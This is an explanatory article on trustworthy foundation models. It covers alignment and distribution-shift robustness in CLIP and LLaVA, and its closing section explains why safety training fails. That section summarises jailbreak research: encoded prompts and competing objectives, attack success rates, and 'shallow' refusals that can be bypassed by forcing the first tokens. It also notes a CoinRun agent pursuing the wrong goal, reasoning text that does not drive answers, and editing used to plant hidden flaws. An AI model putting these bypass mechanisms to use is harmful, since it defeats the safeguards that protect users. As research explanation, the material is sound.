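# Trustworthy deployment of foundation models: alignment, robustness, interpretability and controllability together

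## What makes a deployed foundation model trustworthy, and why name four requirements?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks or use directly. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* because each such model is incomplete by itself but serves as the common basis for many more specific systems. Their early examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP.

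In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues singled out two traits of foundation models that bear directly on trust. First, a model's abilities come from training rather than from developers writing them in, and sometimes nobody expects them. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and it could take on a new task from a written description alone, although nobody had trained it to do so or foreseen that it would. Second, developers build many products on very few models, so a flaw in one model passes to every system built on it. They concluded that nobody could yet say whether these models were a trustworthy foundation.

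### From training data to use

Multi-modal models handle more than one kind of data. The organisers of *Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA)*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, sort them into two families: language models that also work with images, audio or video, and generative models that produce new content. The first family includes vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, 2025) describes these models as a pretrained vision encoder joined to a large language model.

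In the usual design a small third part, the projector, sits between the two. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns them into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) v₁, …, vₙ that record what it has picked out. The language model cannot use these directly, because it works on tokens, the word fragments into which it breaks text, and represents each token by a vector of a different kind. The projector converts one kind into the other. In the simplest version it multiplies each image vector by a matrix, hᵢ = W vᵢ. The language model then treats the converted vectors h as though they were words in the prompt and writes its answer y token by token, so that the probability of the whole answer to a question x is

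p(y | h, x) = p(y₁ | h, x) · p(y₂ | h, x, y₁) · p(y₃ | h, x, y₁, y₂) · …

The language model gets all its information about the picture through h, so if the encoder misreads the picture, no later part of the system can check the pixels. Mao and Yang (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* that LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP all relied on CLIP's image representation, so an attacker who alters a picture to fool CLIP will also fool these systems. This is an example of the inherited flaws that Bommasani and colleagues described.

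A foundation model is trained in stages before it reaches users. In pre-training, it learns to predict hidden words or the next word in a text, which doesn't require people to label the data. A vision-language model is then trained on pictures paired with text so that its vision and language parts work together. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to stated norms. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

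Adaptation comes next and covers any change to the trained model for a new purpose. A company may fine-tune the model, which means training its weights further on a smaller, more specific dataset, or it may edit a single fact. Deployment is a separate decision. Bommasani and colleagues ask for much more rigorous testing and auditing of models that affect people's lives than of models that stay in research. Such testing can go wrong when somebody adapts a model after its safety training, because users then get different weights from the ones its developer trained for safety and tested.

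### Trust and trustworthiness

People's trust in a model is separate from whether the model deserves it, and a questionnaire can measure only their trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two using the idea of a contract, meaning the behaviour a user expects of a model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil it. A person trusts the model if they believe it will fulfil the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. On this account, trust requires vulnerability, so there is none to measure when a wrong answer can do no harm. Studies that ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task would therefore evaluate neither trust nor trustworthiness.

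Trust is *warranted* when trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a model has an attractive interface and also predicts well. Users who trust it for the interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even while the predictions are good. Users who trust it for its record would trust it less if that record worsened. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment that measures how much people trust a model, secretly improves or worsens the model, and then measures their trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted. They also cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. People misuse a tool when they trust it more than it deserves, and they leave a good tool unused when they trust it too little.

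Warranted trust and well-placed trust are not always the same, as the interface example implies. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, under which warranted trust will mostly be appropriate but appropriate trust need not be warranted. Warranted trust, the causal notion, is the safer basis for deployment decisions because trust that is right by luck gives no protection when the model changes.

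A deployed model is trustworthy for a stated use when what it can do warrants people's reliance on it for that use. Some philosophers object that only a party with motives or goodwill can be worthy of trust, and that a model has neither. This is a serious objection to the word "trustworthy" but a much weaker one to the idea, and Jacovi and colleagues allow that *reliance* may be the better term where people attribute no intent to an automated system. The definition must include the use because a model's performance can vary with where it is deployed. A classifier of medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training set and badly on samples with features that were rare in that set, so it may deserve reliance in one hospital and not in another. A foundation model has no single use before adaptation, which is one reason why, as Bommasani and colleagues remark, it is easier to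 reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users.

Accuracy alone does not make a model trustworthy either, because what people can safely use a model for also depends on what they can find out about it. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right for 90% of the applicants in one group and 10% in another group of equal size. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss, and only a loan officer who knows this pattern can tell when to rely on the score. A list of requirements for trustworthy models therefore needs something besides good performance. This argument comes from Jacovi and colleagues, though the percentages here are only for illustration.

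They describe two routes to warranted trust. In the first, a person understands how the model actually reasons and finds that reasoning acceptable, as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. In the second, the person relies on the model's record, as a patient may trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The second route amounts to trusting the evaluation. That trust is warranted only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will meet, the world does not change much in between, and a good score implies the ability to keep the contract. Each of these assumptions can fail for a foundation model, and the first two fail whenever it meets unfamiliar inputs.

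### Four failures and what varies in each

Large multi-modal models can fail their users in four ways: they can make errors on inputs unlike their training data, change in unintended ways when adapted, give little insight into their decisions, and produce output that users cannot control precisely. Some notation helps show why these problems are different. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input x, and let A(x) be the set of outputs that its developers and users would accept for that input, given their goals and the norms they want followed. *Alignment* means that the model does what these people intend, so that f(x; θ) falls within A(x), at least with high probability.

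*Robustness* concerns changes in the inputs while the weights stay fixed. The inputs may come from a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P, such as photographs from a new camera or questions in a dialect. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. The model is robust to the shift if f(x; θ) is about as likely to lie in A(x) for inputs from Q as for inputs from P.

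Adaptation replaces the weights θ with new weights θ′ for some purpose, and that purpose also changes which outputs are acceptable on some inputs, turning A into A′. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on radiology reports wants different answers about X-rays, without making the model more likely to help with fraud. The adapted model is stable if f(x; θ′) lies in A′(x) for every input x, including the many inputs where A′ and A are the same, which the people adapting the model seldom check.

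The other two failures can occur without any change in the inputs or weights. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can correctly find out why a model produced an output, so the variable is the observer's knowledge. The definition includes "correctly" because an explanation can be false. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that existing vision-language models often produce answers without using the contents of the reasoning text they write first. In those cases, a reader who took the text for the cause of the answer would be wrong.

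*Controllability* is the degree to which users and operators can steer the model's output to a stated target, and can correct or stop the model. For example, if an operator asks for an explanation suited to a ten-year-old, a controllable model provides one instead of using specialist vocabulary.

The four requirements match the four failures neatly, except for alignment. Robustness, interpretability and controllability each address one failure. The remaining failure is unintended change, and the matching requirement is that alignment should survive the adaptation. Alignment is therefore both a property that a model can lose and the standard, the set A, for judging the other three requirements.

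That second role is easiest to see with robustness. A survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), *AI Alignment*, describes an agent trained on the video game CoinRun that often ran to the end of the level and passed by coins that the researchers had moved elsewhere. The agent still played skillfully after the change, but it was pursuing the wrong objective. Someone who measured only skill would call it robust. Control also needs a standard, because an operator who can produce any output can produce harmful ones, and only A separates the targets that a model should meet from those it should refuse. Interpretability depends less on the standard, since an explanation can be correct whatever anybody wants from the model, but the standard still determines which explanations are worth having. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks that the number of commas in a text should not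 affect a decision. An explanation that shows whether the model counts commas is useful to that user because it bears on the contract, while an equally accurate explanation of some other part of the computation may be useless.

Nobody can write A down in full, and people disagree about what belongs in it. Ji and colleagues note that alignment has no universally accepted definition. "Human intentions" may be those of one person or of humanity, and they may mean literal instructions, the wishes behind them, or the preferences people show through their behavior. A model that follows an instruction literally can be aligned under one of these readings and misaligned under another.

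### Two lists under one vocabulary

Ji and colleagues treat alignment as the overall goal and give an aligned system four characteristics, which they abbreviate as RICE: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A robust system operates reliably across diverse situations and under attack. An interpretable system makes decisions people can understand, and its reasoning is truthful and open to view. A controllable system lets people direct its behaviour and intervene when they need to, which includes not resisting shutdown. An ethical system follows society's norms and values. They describe the four as "intermediate objectives in service of alignment".

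Ji and colleagues also connect the objectives to a cycle of building and checking a system. Developers train the system to meet stated requirements by giving it feedback and preparing it for distribution shift. Then they and others gather evidence on whether it meets them, set rules for its use, and revise the requirements for the next round. No stage serves only one objective. Ji and colleagues class reinforcement learning from human feedback as mainly a means to controllability and ethicality, with robustness as a secondary aim, while adversarial training (training on inputs designed to cause failure) serves robustness first and controllability second. If that is right, a developer who works on one requirement usually affects another, whether or not anyone measures the effect.

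The other list comes from doctoral research at the University of Virginia on large multi-modal models, and it starts from the four failures set out above. Its aims are alignment, detecting safety risks that arise when somebody modifies a model, interpretability, and control over reasoning and output at the time of use. Alignment here means agreement with up-to-date information, so the model's answers should change when the facts do. Dongliang Guo, a doctoral student at the university, lists two papers from 2025 on the first two aims, one on editing outdated knowledge in multi-modal models and one on using editing to plant hidden flaws. The work on control adjusts how expert an answer sounds.

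"Alignment" therefore means different things in the two lists. A model that names last year's office-holder is misaligned in the Virginia sense, though it may follow every norm that Ji and colleagues have in mind. If a model has current facts but helps a user stalk someone, it is aligned in the Virginia sense and badly misaligned in theirs. The definition based on A(x) covers both cases, because people who ask a factual question ordinarily want the current answer. In work on multi-modal models, "aligning" pictures and text also means bringing their internal representations into correspondence, which is a technical step in building or prompting a model and does not ensure that the model follows anyone's intentions.

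The lists also differ on controllability, which mainly means oversight, correction and shutdown for Ji and colleagues and fitting an answer to its reader in the Virginia research. One entry, detecting risks after a modification, is something people do to a model, while the others are properties of the model. The Virginia research lists distribution shift first among the failures but does not name robustness among its four aims. A usable set of requirements has to combine robustness and the broad sense of alignment from Ji and colleagues with the Virginia research's attention to the effects of adaptation.

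### What the four leave out

Longer lists exist. Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, survey nine dimensions: bias and fairness, alignment, security, privacy, hallucination (confident false statements), uncertainty, distribution shift, explainability, and the detection of AI-generated content. They group such concerns under reliability, which means that a model can perform its intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, and responsibility, which means that its behaviour agrees with ethical principles and social values. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Jacovi and colleagues use as a source of possible contracts, have seven requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) includes privacy, fairness and accountability as well as validity, safety, security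 and explainability.

| | Ji and colleagues | Virginia research | Yang and colleagues | European guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The goal above all the others | Agreement with current information | One dimension of nine | No entry of its own |
| Robustness | Objective | No aim of its own | Distribution shift; security | Technical robustness and safety |
| Interpretability | Objective | Aim | Explainability | Transparency |
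| Controllability | Objective | Aim | No entry of its own | Human agency and oversight |
| Fairness | Part of ethicality | Absent | Bias and fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Privacy | No objective of its own | Absent | Privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Accountability | No objective of its own | Absent | No entry of its own | Accountability |

A longer list can still be incomplete, since the nine dimensions of Yang and colleagues do not name controllability. But the list of four does have real omissions, including fairness. Alignment can cover fairness as one of the norms that define A, but only if someone includes it and specifies which kind. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the formal measures (individual fairness, demographic parity, equal error rates) capture different parts of what society demands, and that no solution satisfies all of them.

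Privacy fits the four requirements less well. A model may answer every ordinary question acceptably yet reveal personal records from its training data to an attacker who knows how to extract them. The wrong may also lie in the collection of the data, before there was any model to test. Accountability concerns who must answer for harm and make it good, not the model itself. No change to the weights can settle that; organisations and, in some places, legal duties must. For a use whose contract includes confidentiality or redress, as a hospital's would, a model could meet all four requirements and still not warrant reliance.

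## What happens when inputs differ from the training data?

A vision-language model's inputs can shift from the training distribution in their pictures, their words or both. Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025) separate these three cases in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*. In a *visual shift*, the pictures change while the questions stay much the same. For example, a model tuned on everyday photographs might receive X-rays while users still ask what the picture shows. In a *text shift*, the questions change but the pictures don't, as when users ask about the same photographs in Korean. In a *joint shift*, both change, as when a clinic in Seoul sends X-rays with questions in Korean. A joint shift can also change how words and pictures relate to each other. For example, "mass" means a lump beside an X-ray but a service beside a photograph of a church.

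Oh and colleagues take P to be the instruction-tuning data, the example conversations about pictures that developers use to train the assembled model. An input can therefore be unfamiliar by their definition even if the picture encoder was pre-trained on thousands of similar pictures.

A second distinction is between natural and synthetic shifts. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift *natural* if the test images are unmodified and *synthetic* if researchers altered existing images to test robustness. They study shifts from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set with new photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from odd angles. Synthetic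 shifts include added noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes computed to make the model fail.

Tests that apply blur or compression are called synthetic, but these changes often occur in ordinary use with no attacker involved, as *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) points out. Adversarial changes are different because someone chooses them to fool a particular model.

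Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. One reason is that a robustness guarantee may cover only the changes in a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can do, and Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that natural shifts may not fit it. For example, a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 2/255 doesn't apply when a photographer steps to the left, because nearly every pixel then changes by more than that.

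### Effective robustness

Ranking models by their accuracy on the shifted test set confuses robustness with general skill. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted set, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

Their remedy starts from a regularity. They plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models by accuracy on the standard test and on ImageNetV2, and after a rescaling of the axes the points lay almost exactly on a line. A model's standard accuracy x therefore predicts its shifted accuracy, β(x). *Effective robustness* is whatever a model f achieves beyond the prediction:

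ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If the line predicted 68% for the first model above and 80% for the second, their effective robustness would be +7 and −4 points (the two predictions are invented for illustration).

A positive ρ isn't always worth having. A change to training can lower both accuracies and still raise ρ, if standard accuracy falls by more than the line predicts from the drop in shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, τ, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial examples had an average ρ of 6.7 points. But among those of one standard design, ResNet-50, the average τ was −8.5 points, because they were wrong more often even though their predictions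 were more consistent from frame to frame.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach in the whole collection that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't help reliably. On shifts between datasets, the best gains were 1 to 2 points. Two models trained on the same 300 million Google images had gains of 1.1 and −0.23 points.

### CLIP and the data behind it

A year later, CLIP seemed to have the robustness those models lacked. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because CLIP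 needs no labelled ImageNet examples. Radford, Kim and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP loses 6 points of accuracy, compared with 12 for typical ImageNet models.

CLIP was the first kind of model with large gains in effective robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) concluded that the variety of the training pictures accounted for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. They considered five possible causes: language supervision, the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive training objective. To isolate the effect of language supervision,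 they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with captions and another on the same pictures with class labels. The captioned model fell roughly on the ordinary ImageNet line. Size was already an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random fraction of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness. Language helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied web pictures that nobody had sorted into classes.

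*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern across more training sets. CLIP models were robust to shifts from ImageNet when trained on web collections, but not when trained on the captioned ImageNet pictures.

This finding affects how to interpret CLIP's score. The formula for ρ treats ImageNet as the familiar distribution, which is right for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on images from the web. A high ρ may therefore mean that CLIP copes well with unfamiliar pictures, or that the test pictures ρ counts as unfamiliar resemble much of its training data.

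Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to tell these apart for *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, with thresholds set so that 98% of the pictures accepted into each class belonged there. They then trained one CLIP model from scratch on the resulting 57 million photographs, and others on sets of the same size that included renditions.

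| Training set (57 million pictures each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.62% | 40.66% |

Removing renditions, such as drawings and paintings, from a CLIP model's training data hardly affected its accuracy on photographs but cut its accuracy on renditions by nearly half. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed stray photographs from the rendition test sets, the photographs-only model's accuracy dropped to 17.81%. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data but left in at least 11 million other renditions, so CLIP's continued good performance was weaker evidence of real generalization than it had seemed.

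On unfamiliar *photographs*, however, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the photographs-only model had as much effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. Renditions in the training data therefore explain CLIP's success with renditions, but not its success with odd angles and backgrounds. Web photographs may cover those too, but the experiment didn't test this by removing such photographs. It also used at most 57 million pictures, though the pattern was steady from 4 million upwards, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger sets.

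Training on a variety of image styles can partly make up for leaving one style out. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of data. With almost nothing but photographs in training, accuracy on sketches was 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised it to 30.1%. That closed a little under half of the gap to a model whose training data included sketches of the tested classes, which reached 44.3%. Variety failed to help with "quickdraw" pictures, which are crude doodles made of a few lines. Kempf and colleagues found that, inside the model, doodles share too few intermediate features with other styles for what the model has learned about those styles to carry over.

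They also found that adding sketches of some classes to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes, from 30.1% to 28.1%. They attribute this to a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of certain classes, the model can treat being a sketch as evidence for those classes. When they instead used sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A hospital could have the same problem if it tried to improve a model's accuracy on scans from a new machine by adding examples for only two of its ten diagnoses. The model could then treat the look of that machine's scans as evidence for those two.

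*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports results for one CLIP model, the mid-sized ViT-B/16, under both natural and adversarial shift. Its zero-shot accuracy is 68.35% on ImageNet, 61.90% on ImageNetV2 and 48.30% on sketches. The 6.45-point drop on ImageNetV2 is about the same as in 2021. The model scores 77.60% on a set of artistic renditions, but that set has only 200 classes and so fewer wrong answers to choose from. The score therefore doesn't show that the model handles art better than photographs. When the images are adversarially altered, its accuracy falls to 0.00% on ImageNet and at most 0.01% on each of the shifted sets. A model can thus be unusually robust to new photographs and still have no resistance to someone trying to fool it. Fine-tuning can also remove part of the natural robustness.

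### Measuring the loss in written answers

In these experiments, a model chooses a label. Later tests cover more tasks, and *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also includes marking out objects in a picture and answering questions about it, under naturally difficult conditions. Free-form answers are hard to score, however, because a question such as "What is happening here?" has many good answers, so accuracy has no obvious meaning.

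Oh and colleagues turn to information theory. The *entropy* H of a distribution measures how spread out it is. The *mutual information* between queries and responses is the entropy of all the model's responses taken together, minus the average entropy of its responses to a single query:

I(query; response) = H(response) − H(response given query).

The mutual information between queries and replies is zero when a model gives the same reply to every query. It is high when replies vary widely across queries and each query largely determines its reply. Ordinary instruction tuning raises a lower bound on this mutual information for the training answers.

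The raw number can't be compared between subjects. Suppose, in their example, that a model's mutual information is 2.0 on general questions and 1.0 on medical ones. It doesn't follow that the model is half as good at medicine. Medical answers may draw on a narrower vocabulary, so that even perfect answers would have less entropy to begin with. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the value for reference answers to the same queries, and call the result *effective mutual information*:

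EMI = I(query; model response) − I(query; reference response).

If reference answers scored 2.5 on the general questions and 1.1 on the medical ones (illustrative figures), the model's EMI would be −0.5 and −0.1, respectively. The model would be closer to the reference in medicine, even though its raw score is lower there. EMI works much like effective robustness, which also subtracts a baseline before comparing.

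The loss under a shift is the EMI on familiar data P minus the EMI on new data Q. Oh and colleagues prove a ceiling on this loss. In its simpler form,

EMI(P) − EMI(Q) ≤ Ĥ · [√JS(Pᵥ, Qᵥ) + √JS(Pₜ, Qₜ)] + 8 · (δ_P + δ_Q)^¼.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. The first JS term measures the difference between the old and new pictures, and the second measures the difference between the old and new texts. Ĥ is the largest combined entropy of the reference and model answers to any one query, so open-ended questions raise the upper bound. δ_P and δ_Q limit how far the model's responses as a whole differ from the reference responses on each dataset. The general form adds terms for changes in which pictures accompany which texts and for changes in the right answer to the same query.

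The simpler form assumes that the pictures accompanying any given text have the same distribution before and after the shift. If the texts are also unchanged, as in a pure visual shift, then the pictures overall must be unchanged too, which means there was no shift. Visual-only shift therefore strictly needs the general form, although Oh and colleagues present it as a special case of the simpler one. The ceiling is also too high for the formula to guarantee much. If δ_P + δ_Q is as small as 0.01, the last term alone is about 2.5, which exceeds the entire mutual information in the medical example. The formula is more useful as a testable list of factors that should make losses larger.

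### The test on four models

Oh and colleagues tested two generations of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, in two sizes each. The familiar data were questions about everyday photographs like those in LLaVA's instruction tuning. For the synthetic shifts they applied blur or frost to the pictures at three strengths, and typing errors or synonyms to the questions at two. All combinations of these with the unaltered versions gave 34 shifts. For the natural shifts they took more varied pictures, sorted into three groups by distance from the familiar ones, and put the questions into German, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Arabic and Hindi, which gave 27. (GPT-4 made the translations, so by the stricter definition of Taori and colleagues the text half of these shifts isn't natural.)

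They first measured performance by *win rate*, the share of queries on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Win rate fell for all four models as the shifts became more severe, whether the pictures or the text shifted. It fell further when both shifted together than when only one did. Testing only new pictures with familiar questions, and new questions with familiar pictures, therefore misses the worst case, in which both are new.

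EMI followed the win rate fairly well. Across the four models, the rank correlation (1 would mean identical ordering) ran from 0.65 to 0.79 on synthetic shifts and from 0.46 to 0.72 on natural ones. The measured loss in EMI also rose with the estimated ceiling, with a correlation of 0.75 on synthetic shifts and 0.57 on natural ones. The ceiling therefore accounts for about a third (0.57²) of the variation in natural losses. Entropies of text are hard to estimate from small samples, and the results depend on the method used. Over 24 combinations of estimators, the correlation with the ceiling ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. Scoring with EMI took about 15 seconds once its estimator was trained, compared with 33 minutes for GPT-4o as a judge.

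GPT-4 was a weak choice of judge because it compared the answers using captions, without seeing the pictures, and had also written the reference answers. The win rate therefore partly measures resemblance to GPT-4, and EMI can agree with it for that reason, since EMI uses reference answers too. The age of the models also limits the results. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and LLaVA-NeXT from January 2024, and a later model with more multilingual training could lose much less from a switch to Hindi. The ordering of the shifts is more likely to carry over to later models than the size of the losses.

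EMI is based on mutual information, which measures how much responses depend on queries, regardless of what the responses say. A model that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would have the same mutual information as a model that labelled them all correctly. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI stays close to a measure of preference when the model's answers are distributed almost like the reference answers, but a severe shift is likely to break that condition. They acknowledge that relevance is only one quality of an answer. Harmfulness is another, since clear instructions for making a poison are highly relevant to a request for them. A high EMI therefore doesn't guarantee that a response is in A(x), the set of acceptable outputs defined in the previous section.

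### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

A model that can't be made to work on every input could at least abstain when an input looks unusual. Yang and colleagues rightly treat detecting out-of-distribution inputs separately from generalizing to them, because detection prevents some wrong answers without making the model more capable. Usually, the system computes a familiarity score s(x) for each input, and the model answers only if s(x) is above a threshold.

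An invented example shows the effect of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a system gets 90% of 900 familiar inputs right and 40% of 100 unfamiliar ones, making 150 errors in total. A detector is then added that stops 80 of the unfamiliar inputs and, by mistake, 90 of the familiar ones. Within each group, it stops right and wrong answers in proportion to how often they occur. The errors fall to 93, but 170 inputs get no answer, including 113 that the system would have answered correctly. Of the remaining errors, 81 are on familiar inputs, so a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch them.

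Some methods try to predict errors directly. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one for CLIP. It uses ImageNet training pictures to model how each class's image vectors are distributed, including their average and spread, and uses this to estimate how reliable a prediction is. The method separated right from wrong predictions better than the rival methods on ImageNetV2 and on artificially corrupted pictures. It had more difficulty with ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that researchers selected because a standard classifier got them wrong. The paper interprets this as a sign of the limits of detectors that rely on example data. The detector is fitted to a sample of pictures, much as the classifier is, so both can fail on the same photograph.

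Thresholds also transfer poorly between sites. A threshold that rejects 5% of good inputs at one hospital may reject nearly all of them at another with a different scanner, or miss every bad input if the scanner's fault is subtle. With foundation models, it is also unclear which data the score should compare an input with. Few deployers can inspect the pre-training data, so a detector has to use a stand-in such as ImageNet, and the experiments with renditions show how far a stand-in can differ from the data the model was trained on.

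Checking inputs in bulk is easier. The image and text terms in Oh and colleagues' upper bound on the loss in EMI can be computed without reference answers, and these terms alone still correlated moderately with the actual loss. A deployer could compare each month's images and questions with the test set and re-evaluate the model when they differ substantially. This would warn the deployer that a published accuracy figure no longer applies, though it couldn't identify which answers are wrong.

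Abstention only protects people if somebody else can take the case, such as a radiologist who reads the scans that the system passes over. It does not stop harmful requests in ordinary language, because these are as familiar as any other input. When developers rely on the model itself to decline, without a separate detector in front of it, unfamiliar inputs can also weaken that trained behaviour.

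## Does behaviour learned in safety training hold on unfamiliar inputs?

A model learns to refuse harmful requests from examples, much as it learns to recognise dogs, so its refusals can also fail on inputs unlike those examples. Safety training usually starts with demonstrations. People write good responses to a set of prompts, including refusals where the prompt is harmful, and the model learns to reproduce them. If r is the demonstrated response to a prompt x, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

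L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁; θ),

a loss that is small when the model gives every token of the demonstration a high probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the first section described, usually comes next. The second model in that method, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons to give each response a score R, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

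probability that people prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))).

A two-point lead in reward score, for example, corresponds to an 88% probability of being preferred. A penalty usually keeps the main model close to its starting point while it is trained to produce high-scoring responses. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons to make preferred responses more probable than rejected ones.

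Each of these steps depends on somebody thinking of a danger and then writing or judging a response to it. Pre-training does not require this work. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) lists webpages, books, dialogue, multilingual text, scientific publications and code among the usual sources of pre-training data. A model can therefore learn to read a rare language or a computer encoding without seeing a refusal written in it.

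### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call this problem *mismatched generalisation*, meaning that the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. They tested it by rewriting 32 harmful prompts in a common computer encoding. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave an on-topic answer to 34% of the encoded prompts, against 3% of the plain ones. The weakness came from GPT-4's greater ability, since the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read the encoded prompts and answered only 3% of them.

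The other explanation is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. An instruction about the form of the answer may be harmless but make a refusal an unlikely continuation. One such instruction led GPT-4 to answer 22% of the harmful prompts. When Wei and colleagues replaced its key phrase with an ordinary greeting, the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% for plain prompts, so most of the effect came from the wording rather than from adding an instruction.

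Broader safety data should reduce mismatched generalisation, but it can't remove a conflict built into the training objective. Training against known attacks has an even narrower effect. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. But at least one other attack succeeded on each of the 32 prompts.

Wei and colleagues had no access to these models' training data and could confirm their explanations only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats those explanations as a prominent hypothesis. The models are also long out of date, and newer ones differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to about 4% of plain requests and 33% of requests under attack, while Gemini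 3 Pro Preview stayed below 4% in both conditions.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

A more specific explanation concerns where in a response safety training takes effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mainly changes the first few tokens, and they call the result *shallow safety alignment*. The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is a product:

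p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by making its first token very unlikely. The probability of the rest of the answer, given that first token, may stay near 1, in which case the model would complete the harmful answer if anything caused it to begin one.

Qi and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which are available both with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can continue a refusal without safety training because it has learned from ordinary text how refusals continue.

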